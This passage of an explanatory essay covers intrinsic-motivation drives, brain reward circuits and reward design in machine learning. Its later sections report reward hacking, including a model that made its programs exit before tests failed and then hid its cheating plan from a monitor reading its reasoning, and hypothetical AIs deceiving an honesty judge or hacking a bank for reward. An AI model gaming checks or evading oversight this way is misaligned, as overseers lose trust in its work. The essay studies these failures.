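Some researchers have looked for a single drive general enough to replace the many separate ones. It would reward something useful for almost any purpose, such as control over the environment or knowledge of it, with no specific reward for eating or avoiding predators. The animal would learn to eat because starving animals have little control or knowledge. If this worked, evolution would have needed to build only one reward.

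Empowerment is the best-known measure of control. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

E(s) = the maximum of I(A; S′) in situation *s*

Here A is the agent's next action, S′ is the resulting situation, and I is how much information each gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If outcomes don't depend on chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. In the middle of a grid, an agent that can move in four directions has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. In a corner, walls block two of the moves and the agent stays where it is, so it has three possible outcomes and about 1.6 bits. A dead agent has no empowerment. An agent that sought empowerment would therefore have a reason to avoid traps, injuries and starvation.

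The agent would also have a reason to play with a switch that has 1,024 settings, if it could select any of them in one action. The switch would provide 10 bits of empowerment, five times as much as the middle of the grid. Belikov calls this problem "camping on a toy" and thinks that agents probably cannot solve it by themselves. Two agents that can talk have a similar problem. If one sends random messages and the other gives a predictable reply to each, the sender can get as much empowerment as the number of messages allows, although neither has achieved anything.

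Looking only one step ahead causes another difficulty. Belikov describes a device that shows nothing after the first of two button presses, then shows after the second whether the two were different. The first press has no visible effect, so an agent that measures its control one step at a time assigns it no value. Eating poses the same problem, because it preserves an animal's control over its surroundings only hours or days later. Measuring empowerment over many steps avoids this in principle, but the number of possible sequences grows as fast as in Cosmides and Tooby's example of the tiger.

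Curiosity fails in other ways. An agent rewarded whenever its predictions are wrong can keep watching random noise indefinitely, because it will never learn to predict it. Rewarding *improvement* in its predictions prevents this, but the reward disappears once the agent has learned what it can. Another version rewards observations that reveal something about the current state of the world. Belikov points out that an agent can collect this reward indefinitely by throwing a fair die, since each throw provides ln 6 ≈ 1.8 nats of information about which face came up.

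Belikov also examines a method that rewards an agent for developing skills that an observer can tell apart. An agent at the centre of a circle can earn this reward by using a different slice of the circle for each skill, without ever going far from the centre. A reward for novelty would make it go further out.

His remedies are limited energy and a combination of rewards. He proposes a world of predators and prey in which every action uses energy and a tired agent's movements become weak and erratic. An agent that stayed with its switch would gradually lose control of it and have to look for food. He has not yet reported results from this world. If it works, general drives may produce foraging without an innate reward for food, at least in agents that can live long enough to discover the connection between food and control. A young animal that had to starve several times to learn this would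 be at a disadvantage compared with one that had an innate hunger drive.

Combining rewards gives up the idea of a single drive. For an agent that makes pictures, Belikov adds empowerment, a reward for structure and a reward for variety, then subtracts a penalty for each action. Each term has its own weight, and he warns that the agent may still repeat the same few tricks. General drives work better when added to specific ones, as when a bonus for neglected actions helped Sorg and colleagues' forgetful bird.

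None of these general drives favours reproduction either. A hen on her eggs barely moves for three weeks, sees little that is new, and gives up most of her other options. She would score badly on empowerment, novelty and learning, but selection still favours brooding because it benefits her chicks.

Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, might seem to escape these objections. It describes organisms as acting to keep their sensations unsurprising, given a model of the states they expect to be in. Free energy is a quantity that is never smaller than surprise and is easier to calculate. A creature with no particular expectations could avoid surprise by sitting in a dark, silent room. Friston answers that animals expect to be fed, warm and active, so the dark room soon becomes surprising to them.

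Keramati and Gutkin note that their drive can be read as surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the animal in its current state. One of the paper's reviewers, who introduced himself as the author of the free energy principle, objected that their constants *n* and *m* were arbitrary and suggested that the brain might instead minimise errors of prediction. But that approach needs constants too. If an animal's expectations follow a bell curve with mean h* and standard deviation σ, a deviation adds

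(h − h*)² / 2σ²

to its surprise. Suppose it expects a body temperature of 37°C with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a blood sugar level of 5 units with a standard deviation of 1. Being one degree too cold then adds 2 to its surprise, and being one unit short of sugar adds 0.5.

Each expected value is a set point, and each standard deviation determines the weight of a need. The animal minimises one quantity, but evolution still had to supply separate expected values and standard deviations for temperature and blood sugar. The theory can account for the hen by giving her an innate expectation that she will be sitting on eggs in spring, which would serve the same function as a drive to brood.

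## 2016 to 2026: the brain as a learner taught by innate signals

If evolution had to supply separate set points for temperature and blood sugar, some part of the brain must store them and use them to train the parts that learn. Similarly, AI researchers training a neural network choose its architecture, a rule for adjusting its connections, and a cost function, which measures how badly the network is doing. In 2016 Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording argued in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that brains also learn by reducing cost functions. They proposed that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, which differ between brain areas and change as an animal develops.

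Marblestone offers two examples in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came closer to the remembered song or moved further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals and the song stops changing. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations.

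One brain can therefore have many teaching signals, but a teaching signal need not be a drive. For example, a brain area might learn to predict the next sound by reducing its errors, without making any sound pleasant or unpleasant to the animal.

### A part that learns and a part that teaches

Steven Byrnes has since proposed that the innate signals come from one of two parts of the brain, the steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits in detail, and it runs reflexes and supplies primary rewards to the other part, the learning subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Byrnes thinks that it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs become useful only through experience.

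Genes determine the layout and learning rules of the cortex, so it is not a blank slate even if it learns from scratch. On this view, however, genes put no knowledge of food or relatives there. Squirrels and people have similar equipment for learning, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to win respect because their steering subsystems reward different things.

The division would explain why mammals process what they see twice. A mouse runs from a dark shape that grows larger overhead, since the shape is often a hawk. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, genes cannot determine which of its neurons will respond to such shapes, so they cannot connect those neurons to an escape circuit. They can do so in the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem whose wiring is mostly innate. The mouse also needs the visual cortex to learn to recognise things that genes could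 not specify in advance, such as one particular tree.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, says that the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees that it does, and that most evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides and Tooby, would disagree. Some researchers compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network, which would mean the cortex has useful abilities from the start.

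An experiment on ferrets supports Byrnes's side. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported redirecting nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway. The ferrets later responded to lights they could see only through the rewired pathway. So the function of a patch of cortex depends heavily on its input, though some areas could still contain innate knowledge.

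Byrnes goes further and traces every human desire, including the desire for justice, to the steering subsystem. He points out that a game-playing program whose reward is always zero will never start fighting for justice, and that researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus for parenting as well as for aggression. The game-playing example shows that a learner needs some reward, but not that justice has a reward of its own, since people might learn to value justice because it brings them safety or friends.

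### Why genes cannot refer to a learned concept

If the cortex learns from scratch, genes could not attach a reward to the idea of having more descendants, even if selection favoured such a reward. An animal's genome is fixed at conception. Its concepts form later, in connections that start out random, so which neurons come to represent "my descendants" depends on experience and chance. Genes therefore cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the reward system.

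Genes can specify connections from the sense organs, which develop in predictable places. An innate circuit can therefore respond to sweetness, sexual touch or a baby's cry. But no single sensory cue reliably accompanies all the acts that raise fitness and only those acts. Sweetness tended to go with survival, sexual touch with mating, and a baby's cry with a chance to keep a child alive. Each cue covers only one component of fitness, so an animal that has to learn its behaviour needs cues for every component.

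This access problem differs from Robson's argument that an animal has too few offspring to learn from, because the problem would remain even if the animal understood reproduction perfectly. The access problem may explain why people did not evolve a strong wish for many descendants after learning that sex leads to children. Genes could strengthen the appeal of a baby's face but could not attach a reward to the new idea.

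The argument implies that the brain needs several innate cues, but those cues could still feed into one reward. The argument also depends on the cortex having no innate concepts. If Cosmides and Tooby are right that people are born with a concept of "my child", genes could attach a reward to that concept.

People care about things that no innate circuit could recognise. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, although nothing in the brainstem represents "scientist". Byrnes explains such feelings with circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict a particular innate signal from activity in the cortex. After a child has eaten sweets a few times, the thought of sweets activates the circuit that predicts a sweet taste. The steering subsystem receives this prediction and can reward the thought without having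 any concept of sweets. Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these circuits.

Thinking about her grandchildren could become rewarding to a grandmother in this way, because it predicts smiles and hugs. The number of descendants she will have in 200 years doesn't predict any innate signal, which would explain why few people care about it.

An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) fits the proposal. Each time a lever appeared, rats had unpleasantly salty water squirted into their mouths, and they learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that create a need for sodium. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it. If the rats had stored only one value for the lever, that value would still have been negative. They must have learned that the lever predicted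 salt, either with a circuit for that taste or with a more general memory of what followed the lever. Marblestone supports Byrnes's theory but says its details are far from validated.

### Turner's version and the replies

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner imagines engineers who want an AI to value trees. They would like to base its reward on how many trees it believes there are, but they cannot know before training how the network will represent a tree. Turner argues that genes face the same problem with ideas such as death, family or a cheating partner. Either evolution found a solution that engineers could copy, or it found one that they cannot copy, or genes do not refer to most such ideas at all. Turner thinks the last is by far the most likely.

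Genes might be able to pick out the neurons for a concept if it always formed in the same part of the brain. Turner replies that people born blind use the brain areas normally used for vision for other things, yet they care about others as much as sighted people do. But when N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) asked people blind from birth to feel 3D-printed faces, a brain region that responds to faces in sighted people responded in them too. Some concepts may therefore form in roughly predictable places. Even so, such a region contains a vast number of neurons, and a gene would still need a way to pick out the right ones.

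Readers of the essay proposed other solutions. For example, genes might encode a few compressed examples of a tree and connect the reward system to whichever neurons respond to all of them. Turner accepts that this is possible in theory but doubts it would work in practice.

Another suggestion starts from imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and then learns to recognise her. An innate cue thus leads the chick to a much more precise learned concept. This is also why chicks sometimes imprint on people. Turner replies that the chick starts from something it can see, so its genes never have to locate a concept.

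Other readers pointed out that animals controlled hunger, fear and mating long before they had a cortex. As the cortex evolved, it could learn to predict the bodily changes that older circuits produced. The thought of an armed stranger can then become frightening by setting off the bodily fear response. Turner finds some of this plausible, but he asks for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract ideas.

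The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because imprinting and bodily signals both begin with something that innate circuits can detect, as Byrnes's theory does. One reader complained that others might say the method Turner calls roundabout specifies a value directly. Turner put the chance that genes refer directly to several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and later cut it to 3%. These numbers are personal judgements, not the results of a calculation.

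*The heritability of human values* uses evidence from behaviour genetics to criticise the wider theory of values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. Studies have found that identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in their political and religious attitudes, so genes must influence these attitudes. But they could do so indirectly, for example by making people more fearful or more sociable. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing the brain's innate reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. Even a few thousand lines could specify many drives.

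### Cell types in the mouse brain

If the steering subsystem contains a separate circuit for each of many innate tasks, it should have many types of cells. Chen and Macosko looked for this pattern in existing atlases of the mouse brain in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The atlases group neurons into types by which genes are active in them. In 2004 the neuroscientist Richard Masland estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. The atlases contain thousands of types across the whole brain, but the greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Different areas of the cortex mostly contain the same types.

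Chen and Macosko compared the number of neurons in each region, *N*, with the number of types, *T*, using a formula of the form

T = c × Nᵏ

Here *c* and *k* are constants. The reported *k* is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. If *k* were 0.2 for learning and 1.2 for steering, for example, a learning region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types, while a steering region with ten times as many neurons would have about 16 times as many.

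They conclude that evolution enlarged the learning subsystem by making more copies of the same units and expanded the steering subsystem by adding new kinds of cell. They describe the steering subsystem as the animal's reward function, which has to be complex because survival depends on many things. They also cite rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells caused thirst, itching, nausea or a state like social isolation.

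Much of this variety probably has nothing to do with reward. The brainstem also controls breathing, and swallowing alone requires it to activate dozens of head muscles in the right order while checking that food does not enter the airway. Chen and Macosko describe these reflexes but do not estimate how many cell types serve them and how many serve drives. The retina also has dozens of cell types, and it supplies no rewards. A part of the brain may need many cell types simply because it does many specialised jobs.

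Development may explain some of the pattern too. The brainstem and hypothalamus grow from many distinct zones of the embryo, and neurons may keep patterns of gene activity that reflect where they came from. The number of cell types also depends on how they are counted, because cortical neurons often differ gradually and researchers have to decide where one type ends and the next begins. The comparison is between regions of the mouse brain, so it is only indirect evidence about how brains evolved.

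The atlases predate this interpretation, but the preprint is not independent support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko credit him with the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. Their data fit his theory well, but would also fit a steering subsystem with a dozen drives and hundreds of reflexes.

### Proxies that stop working

An innate cue is useful only while it goes with fitness. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that selection keeps such cues reliable. He uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for a mechanism that rejects a harmful action before the action can kill the animal. A bird that spits out a bitter berry does not have to die for selection to act against eating poison. These mechanisms make mistakes, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but Heylighen thinks that selection removes animals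 whose mechanisms mislead them systematically. He adds that evolution has supplemented crude selectors with many refinements and has never combined them into a single measure of value. (The experiment with sugar and brain stimulation suggests that rats do combine some of them.)

Selection can remove a misleading proxy only after the proxy has begun to cost offspring and only if some animals inherit something better. This can take a long time. If a gene for a better proxy raises fitness by 1%, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by about 1% per generation. For the gene to spread from 1% of the population to 99% takes about

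2 ln 99 / 0.01 ≈ 920 generations

For humans, with 25 years to a generation, that is 23,000 years. Refined sugar has been cheap for only a few centuries.

Other animals face similar changes. Chen and Macosko describe caribou that time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat start growing when it is warm enough. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow but not the length of the day, so the caribou now arrive at the wrong time. Mayflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, and some lay their eggs on asphalt because it reflects light the same way. Both cues worked well for a very long time but now systematically mislead the animals.

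A proxy can also mislead animals for many generations in a stable environment. Reed warblers feed any chick that begs in their nest, including a young cuckoo that has thrown out their own eggs. A more suspicious warbler might reject its own chicks by mistake, and cuckoos evolve too, so selection has not removed the problem. Heylighen's claim is therefore most convincing for cues that nothing has evolved to exploit, in slowly changing environments.

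### How an engineer's position differs

Evolution has no foresight and keeps a reward because it helped in the past, while an engineer can change a reward before the environment changes. An engineer can also state a goal in words, as Yudkowsky observed when he compared natural selection with a human designer. But someone who trains a network from scratch still faces Turner's problem with the trees, because a goal stated in English must first be turned into a signal the network can learn from.

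Pretrained models change this, because an engineer can first train a language model on text and then use what it has learned to calculate the reward. For example, one copy of the model might judge whether another copy's answer was honest. Genes could never do this, because each animal starts with an untrained brain. An engineer therefore has less need for a list of crude cues such as sweetness.

A learned concept can still make a poor reward. If an AI receives a reward whenever a judge considers its answer honest, it may learn to give dishonest answers that the judge misses. An innate fear of spiders is less vulnerable to this problem, because people rarely gain anything by finding objects that fool their spider detector. Engineers could try to inspect what the AI has learned, but Byrnes doubts that would be enough. A brain-like system would have millions of concepts, some of them hard to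 describe, and would keep changing as it learned. A company that stopped to check everything might also fall behind competitors that didn't.

Engineers can also usually measure success more easily. They can score an AI at every step, run identical copies with different rewards, and repeat the same situation as often as they need. Robson's argument about too few births is much weaker here, although it still applies to goals whose results take years to appear.

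Evolution's main advantage is that it tested its rewards on enormous numbers of animals in the real world, and those with bad rewards left fewer descendants. Engineers can run many simulations, but a powerful AI might do serious harm the first time its reward failed outside them. Turner points out that people, unlike evolution, can plan, but they may have very few tries.

Some researchers think engineers should copy evolution's design. Chen and Macosko suggest that AI may be hard to align with human wishes partly because it lacks an animal's many opposing drives. But those drives evolved because they raised fitness, and they include aggression. *Steering subsystems* claims only that aligning a part that steers an AI is somewhat simpler than aligning the whole system. A small part is easier to check, but its effects depend on what the rest of the AI learns from it.

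### Three classes of innate signal

Byrnes sorts the signals that a steering subsystem could contain into three classes. The first is the signals an AI would need to become generally intelligent. He thinks curiosity is one of them, at least early in training. An experienced AI might look for information because it had learned that information is useful, but a new one would not know that yet. An AI might also need a drive to pay attention to people and language, because curiosity alone could lead it to study the shapes of clouds forever.

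The second class contains the rest of the human steering subsystem, including hunger, pain, disgust and the drives behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. Byrnes argues that intelligence does not require normal social drives, since some psychopaths understand the world very well and carry out elaborate plans. The third class contains signals that a programmer might invent, such as a reward for increasing a company's bank balance.

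He infers from this that a brain-like AI, meaning one that learns and makes decisions much as a brain does, would by default lack human social drives. Its developers would need the first class. They would probably also use invented rewards, which are easy to program and work well while the AI is not very capable. But nobody yet knows how the brain produces compassion or guilt, and an AI could be useful without either. A capable AI rewarded for the bank balance might then borrow money or hack into the bank, and its reward would not penalize harming people.

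The example of psychopaths does not show that intelligence could develop with no social drives at all. Byrnes himself thinks that psychopaths have some, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. They also grew up among people and learned language from them. Their abilities show only that a person can be intelligent without much guilt or sympathy. If attention to faces and voices is necessary for learning, part of human social motivation belongs in the first class.

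The inference also depends on a clean division between the two subsystems. If the cortex contains innate social knowledge, as many evolutionary psychologists believe, engineers who copied its design might copy some of that knowledge too. Developers also have commercial reasons to build AI that treats people well, so they might work on social drives earlier than Byrnes expects.

Heylighen has a different objection. He argues that language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, absorb human values along with human knowledge. He also thinks a desire for power comes from competition between organisms, which has not shaped AI. But an AI could seek money or computing power because they help with whatever goal it has, even if nothing in its history rewarded competition.

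Byrnes accepts that language models often follow instructions sensibly. He attributes this to their learning mostly by imitating human text, and he does not expect it to carry over to an AI that learns mainly from rewards. Developers now train language models with rewards as well, so the contrast is a matter of degree. Marblestone, who finds Byrnes's account of the brain persuasive, accepts that it would have little bearing on AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence.

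## 1999 to 2026: rewards with several parts in machine learning

Engineers had trouble choosing rewards long before they trained language models with them. A reward given only for success matches the task, but an untrained agent may never earn it. A program learning to ride a bicycle to a distant goal will fall over many times before it arrives by chance. Engineers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards its goal but did not punish it for riding away, so the program learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

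### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle problem to a row of places with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step loses the agent 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each step right, a step right earns 2 points and a step left still loses 1. The agent then gains 1 point on every round trip, so it can do better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step left, a round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally.

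Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The engineer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives its normal reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a life that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

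Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, so the best behaviour stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can make worse behaviour look best in some environment, unless the engineer knows more about the task.

Faster learning depends on choosing a good potential, and the theorem does not guarantee a speedup. The ideal potential is the value function. In the earlier example of a thirsty animal, γ was 0.9, the path had a value of 0.9 and the ridge behind it had a value of 0.81. With these values as potentials, a step from the ridge to the path adds 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and a step back adds 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The agent learns at once that stepping back is a mistake, without waiting for value to spread back from the water.

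In practice the potential is an estimate, because an engineer who knew the exact values would not need to train the agent. For an agent crossing a grid, Ng and colleagues based the estimate on the distance to the goal, and the agent learned much faster. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that such rewards sped up a humanoid robot's training only marginally, although the training was less sensitive to their size than to that of ordinary rewards.

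A drive differs from a potential because it rewards the step for its own sake, every time. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping learns exactly as it would without shaping if its initial value estimates were higher by Φ. A potential is therefore like an innate belief that experience can correct. If water stopped being useful, an agent with a high potential for water would eventually ignore it, but a thirsty animal would keep drinking.

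Because drives are permanent, they can do more good and more harm. The bonus for neglected actions helped Sorg and colleagues' forgetful bird by changing what the bird did for the rest of its life, and a badly chosen drive can do lasting harm in the same way.

### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Most engineers adjust rewards by hand until the agent performs well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world where an agent cannot eat while thirsty.

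Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the four rewards for hunger and thirst. The score was again the number of steps on which the agent was fed, and the designers of the ten best agents received a bonus of $10.

A reward of 1 for every fed step and 0 otherwise would have been enough, because all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added other rewards. The right behaviour still earned the most reward under 83% of the final reward functions when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

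One participant gave the agent 0.3 when it was hungry but not thirsty and −1 when it was both hungry and thirsty. The agent could earn 0.3 on most steps by standing at the water, while a trip to the food risked a series of −1s, so the best policy was to drink forever. The participant had ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed, as 83% of participants did at some point. Only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

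Participants also fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward function that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With an algorithm called DDQN, one person's rejected reward function scored 138,092 out of a possible million, and the one they submitted scored 1,031.

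This test is harsh on the participants, because they were asked to train one good agent and the researchers replaced the algorithms they had chosen. But Booth and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a larger experiment without human designers. They tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning and ranked them by score. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean an identical order).

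Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Agents trained with one reward function averaged 232,055 using DDQN and 107 using A2C, another standard algorithm. The researchers had chosen this reward function for its large gap, so some of the gap was luck. But in 30 new runs, the averages were still about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C.

This is a problem for engineers, who often use one reward function to compare several algorithms. But an animal's rewards only have to suit the brain that learns from them, which is how Singh and colleagues defined an optimal reward function. The result is also a reason for caution about copying human drives into an AI, because the same rewards may produce different behaviour if the AI learns differently from a brain.

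### When the means becomes the end

The agent that drank forever treated a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small mistake can cause this. Its example has three states: a common state, a means and an end. On each step, an agent that tries to leave the common state has a small probability of reaching the means. There it can stay or move on to the end, which always leads back to the common state.

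Suppose the true rewards are 0 for the common state, −1 for the means and 20 for the end, and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 50 at each step. An agent that pursues the end spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step.

Now suppose an engineer wrongly gives the means a reward of +1. Under this reward, the full trip earns 21 in 52 steps, about 0.40 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this world.

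A reward of 1 for the means outweighs a reward of 20 because the agent can collect the 20 only about once in 52 steps. The extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), gives a formula for the threshold. In this example, any reward for the means above 20/51, or about 0.39, makes the agent stay.

The theorem itself is about a particular mistake, which is to mix a state's reward with its value:

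r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

Here r is the true reward, V is the value of the state, and β is the share of value in the mixture. If the common state has a value of 0, the means has a value of about 18.3, because the end is only one step away. Even a small share of that value outweighs the means' true reward of −1. With these numbers, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.07. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any β above 0, the agent gets stuck if the reward for the end is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

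Potential-based shaping avoids this trap. Without discounting, an agent that stays at the means receives no extra reward because its potential doesn't change. It gains potential as it approaches the means and loses the same amount as it leaves.

Engineers can also make the mistake without writing a reward by hand. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a robot that is rewarded only when it reaches a treasure. A person will probably prefer a clip in which the robot gets closer, even if it doesn't arrive. But the program is designed on the assumption that people judge only the reward earned within the clip, so it rewards getting closer. Marklund and colleagues prove that in an idealised case, where people compare single steps and the data are unlimited,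 the learned reward is the same as the value function apart from a constant.

Borja Ibarz and colleagues had already seen this kind of failure in 2018, when they trained agents to play video games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A possible remedy is to score each clip by the reward in it plus the value of the place where it ends, estimating the two separately. Marklund and colleagues suspect that separating them perfectly may be too difficult.

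Their theorem covers only the three-state example. They expect, but have not proved, that similar problems arise wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a useful state with drawbacks is easy to stay in.

### Why animals rarely get stuck

Animals meet both of these conditions. Births are rare, and an animal beside a river could drink all day. Satiety is one reason it doesn't, because each drink reduces the reward for the next. Suppose the means in the example similarly earns 1 on the first step of each visit and −1 on every later step. Staying for a second step would lower the agent's score from 21/52 to 20/53 per step, so the agent moves on at once.

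Rats can keep seeking a reward to their own harm if it bypasses satiety. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats an hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some rats spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. Stimulation didn't become less attractive with use because it doesn't fill the stomach.

Satiety also does little if a drive is too strong to begin with. In the original Hungry-Thirsty experiment, agents with too large a penalty for thirst had too little time to eat. Natural selection would remove animals with this problem, but in an artificial agent it lasts until someone notices it. Some human desires also have no clear point of satiety. For example, some people keep accumulating money they will never spend.

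### One checkable result

The simplest way to train a language model with rewards is to reward correct results. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025 together with its better-known model R1. A program checked the model's answers to mathematics problems and tested its code. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge these answers, because the model might have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

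DeepSeek kept adding terms to its models' rewards because it wanted more than correct answers. Even R1-Zero's reward had a second part, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek gave R1 a further reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its accuracy. For V3.2, released later in 2025, the company added a penalty for length and, on tasks without a checkable answer, separate grading criteria for each prompt.

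A model can also pass a check without doing the task. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make its programs exit before the tests could fail, which counted as success. The researchers then added a penalty to the reward whenever a second model found a plan to cheat in the first model's written reasoning. With enough training, the first model learned to cheat without writing down its plan, so the penalty made the cheating harder to detect.

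### Rubrics

Many questions, including most medical ones, have no single correct answer that a program could check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. A language model wrote the criteria from a reference answer and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another language model then graded answers against these criteria during training. A reward for one checkable result is a special case of this method, with a single criterion.

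The researchers compared this with training in which the judge gave each answer a score from 1 to 10. The best rubric-based version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of clinical conversations, and up to 7% higher on multiple-choice science questions. The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers both in training and on HealthBench, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The gain on multiple-choice questions is harder to explain that way.

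A second experiment suggests that much of the improvement came from the reference answers. Training with simple scores gave 23.9% on HealthBench. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, even without a rubric. Rubrics written without reference answers gave only 32.0%, while those written with them gave 35.9%. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, so automatically written rubrics can match human ones, at least when the model writing them has a good answer to work from.

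Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of combining the criteria. One was a weighted sum, with weights of 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for an avoided pitfall. In the other, the judge considered the whole list and gave one score. The second method worked better, and the researchers say fixed weights may be brittle.

An invented rubric for a question about chest pain shows why. It has two essential criteria, two important ones, two optional ones and one pitfall, for a total weight of 4.9. An answer that meets every criterion except the essential one of telling the patient to call an ambulance scores 3.9/4.9, or 0.80. An answer that avoids the pitfall and meets both essential criteria, one important criterion and no optional ones scores 3.6/4.9, or 0.73, so training would favour the first answer even though it is more dangerous.

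Models can also learn to satisfy a rubric's wording without improving their answers. Zenan Huang and colleagues found this in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) and added a rubric that penalised the model for flattering the user or praising its own answer. Rubrics can also correct weaknesses in simpler rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is right. It also cites a study in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

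### Keeping several rewards apart during training

Engineers often train language models with a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the better ones more likely. How strongly training encourages an answer depends on its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, engineers usually add them up before this calculation.

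*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, shows that this loses information. Suppose an answer earns one point for being correct and one for using the right format, and the model writes two answers. Their normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the answers earn 0 and 1 points or 0 and 2. The model therefore learns no more from an answer that meets both criteria than from an answer that meets only one.

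Their method normalises each reward separately, then adds the results. The better answer now receives 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. A final step rescales the totals so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

In NVIDIA's experiments, the method raised accuracy on AIME by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another, compared with GRPO, and kept more of the answers within a length limit. Other researchers soon adopted it. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into computer programs, explains that when rewards are simply added together, the one that varies most can dominate, even if the others have substantial weight.

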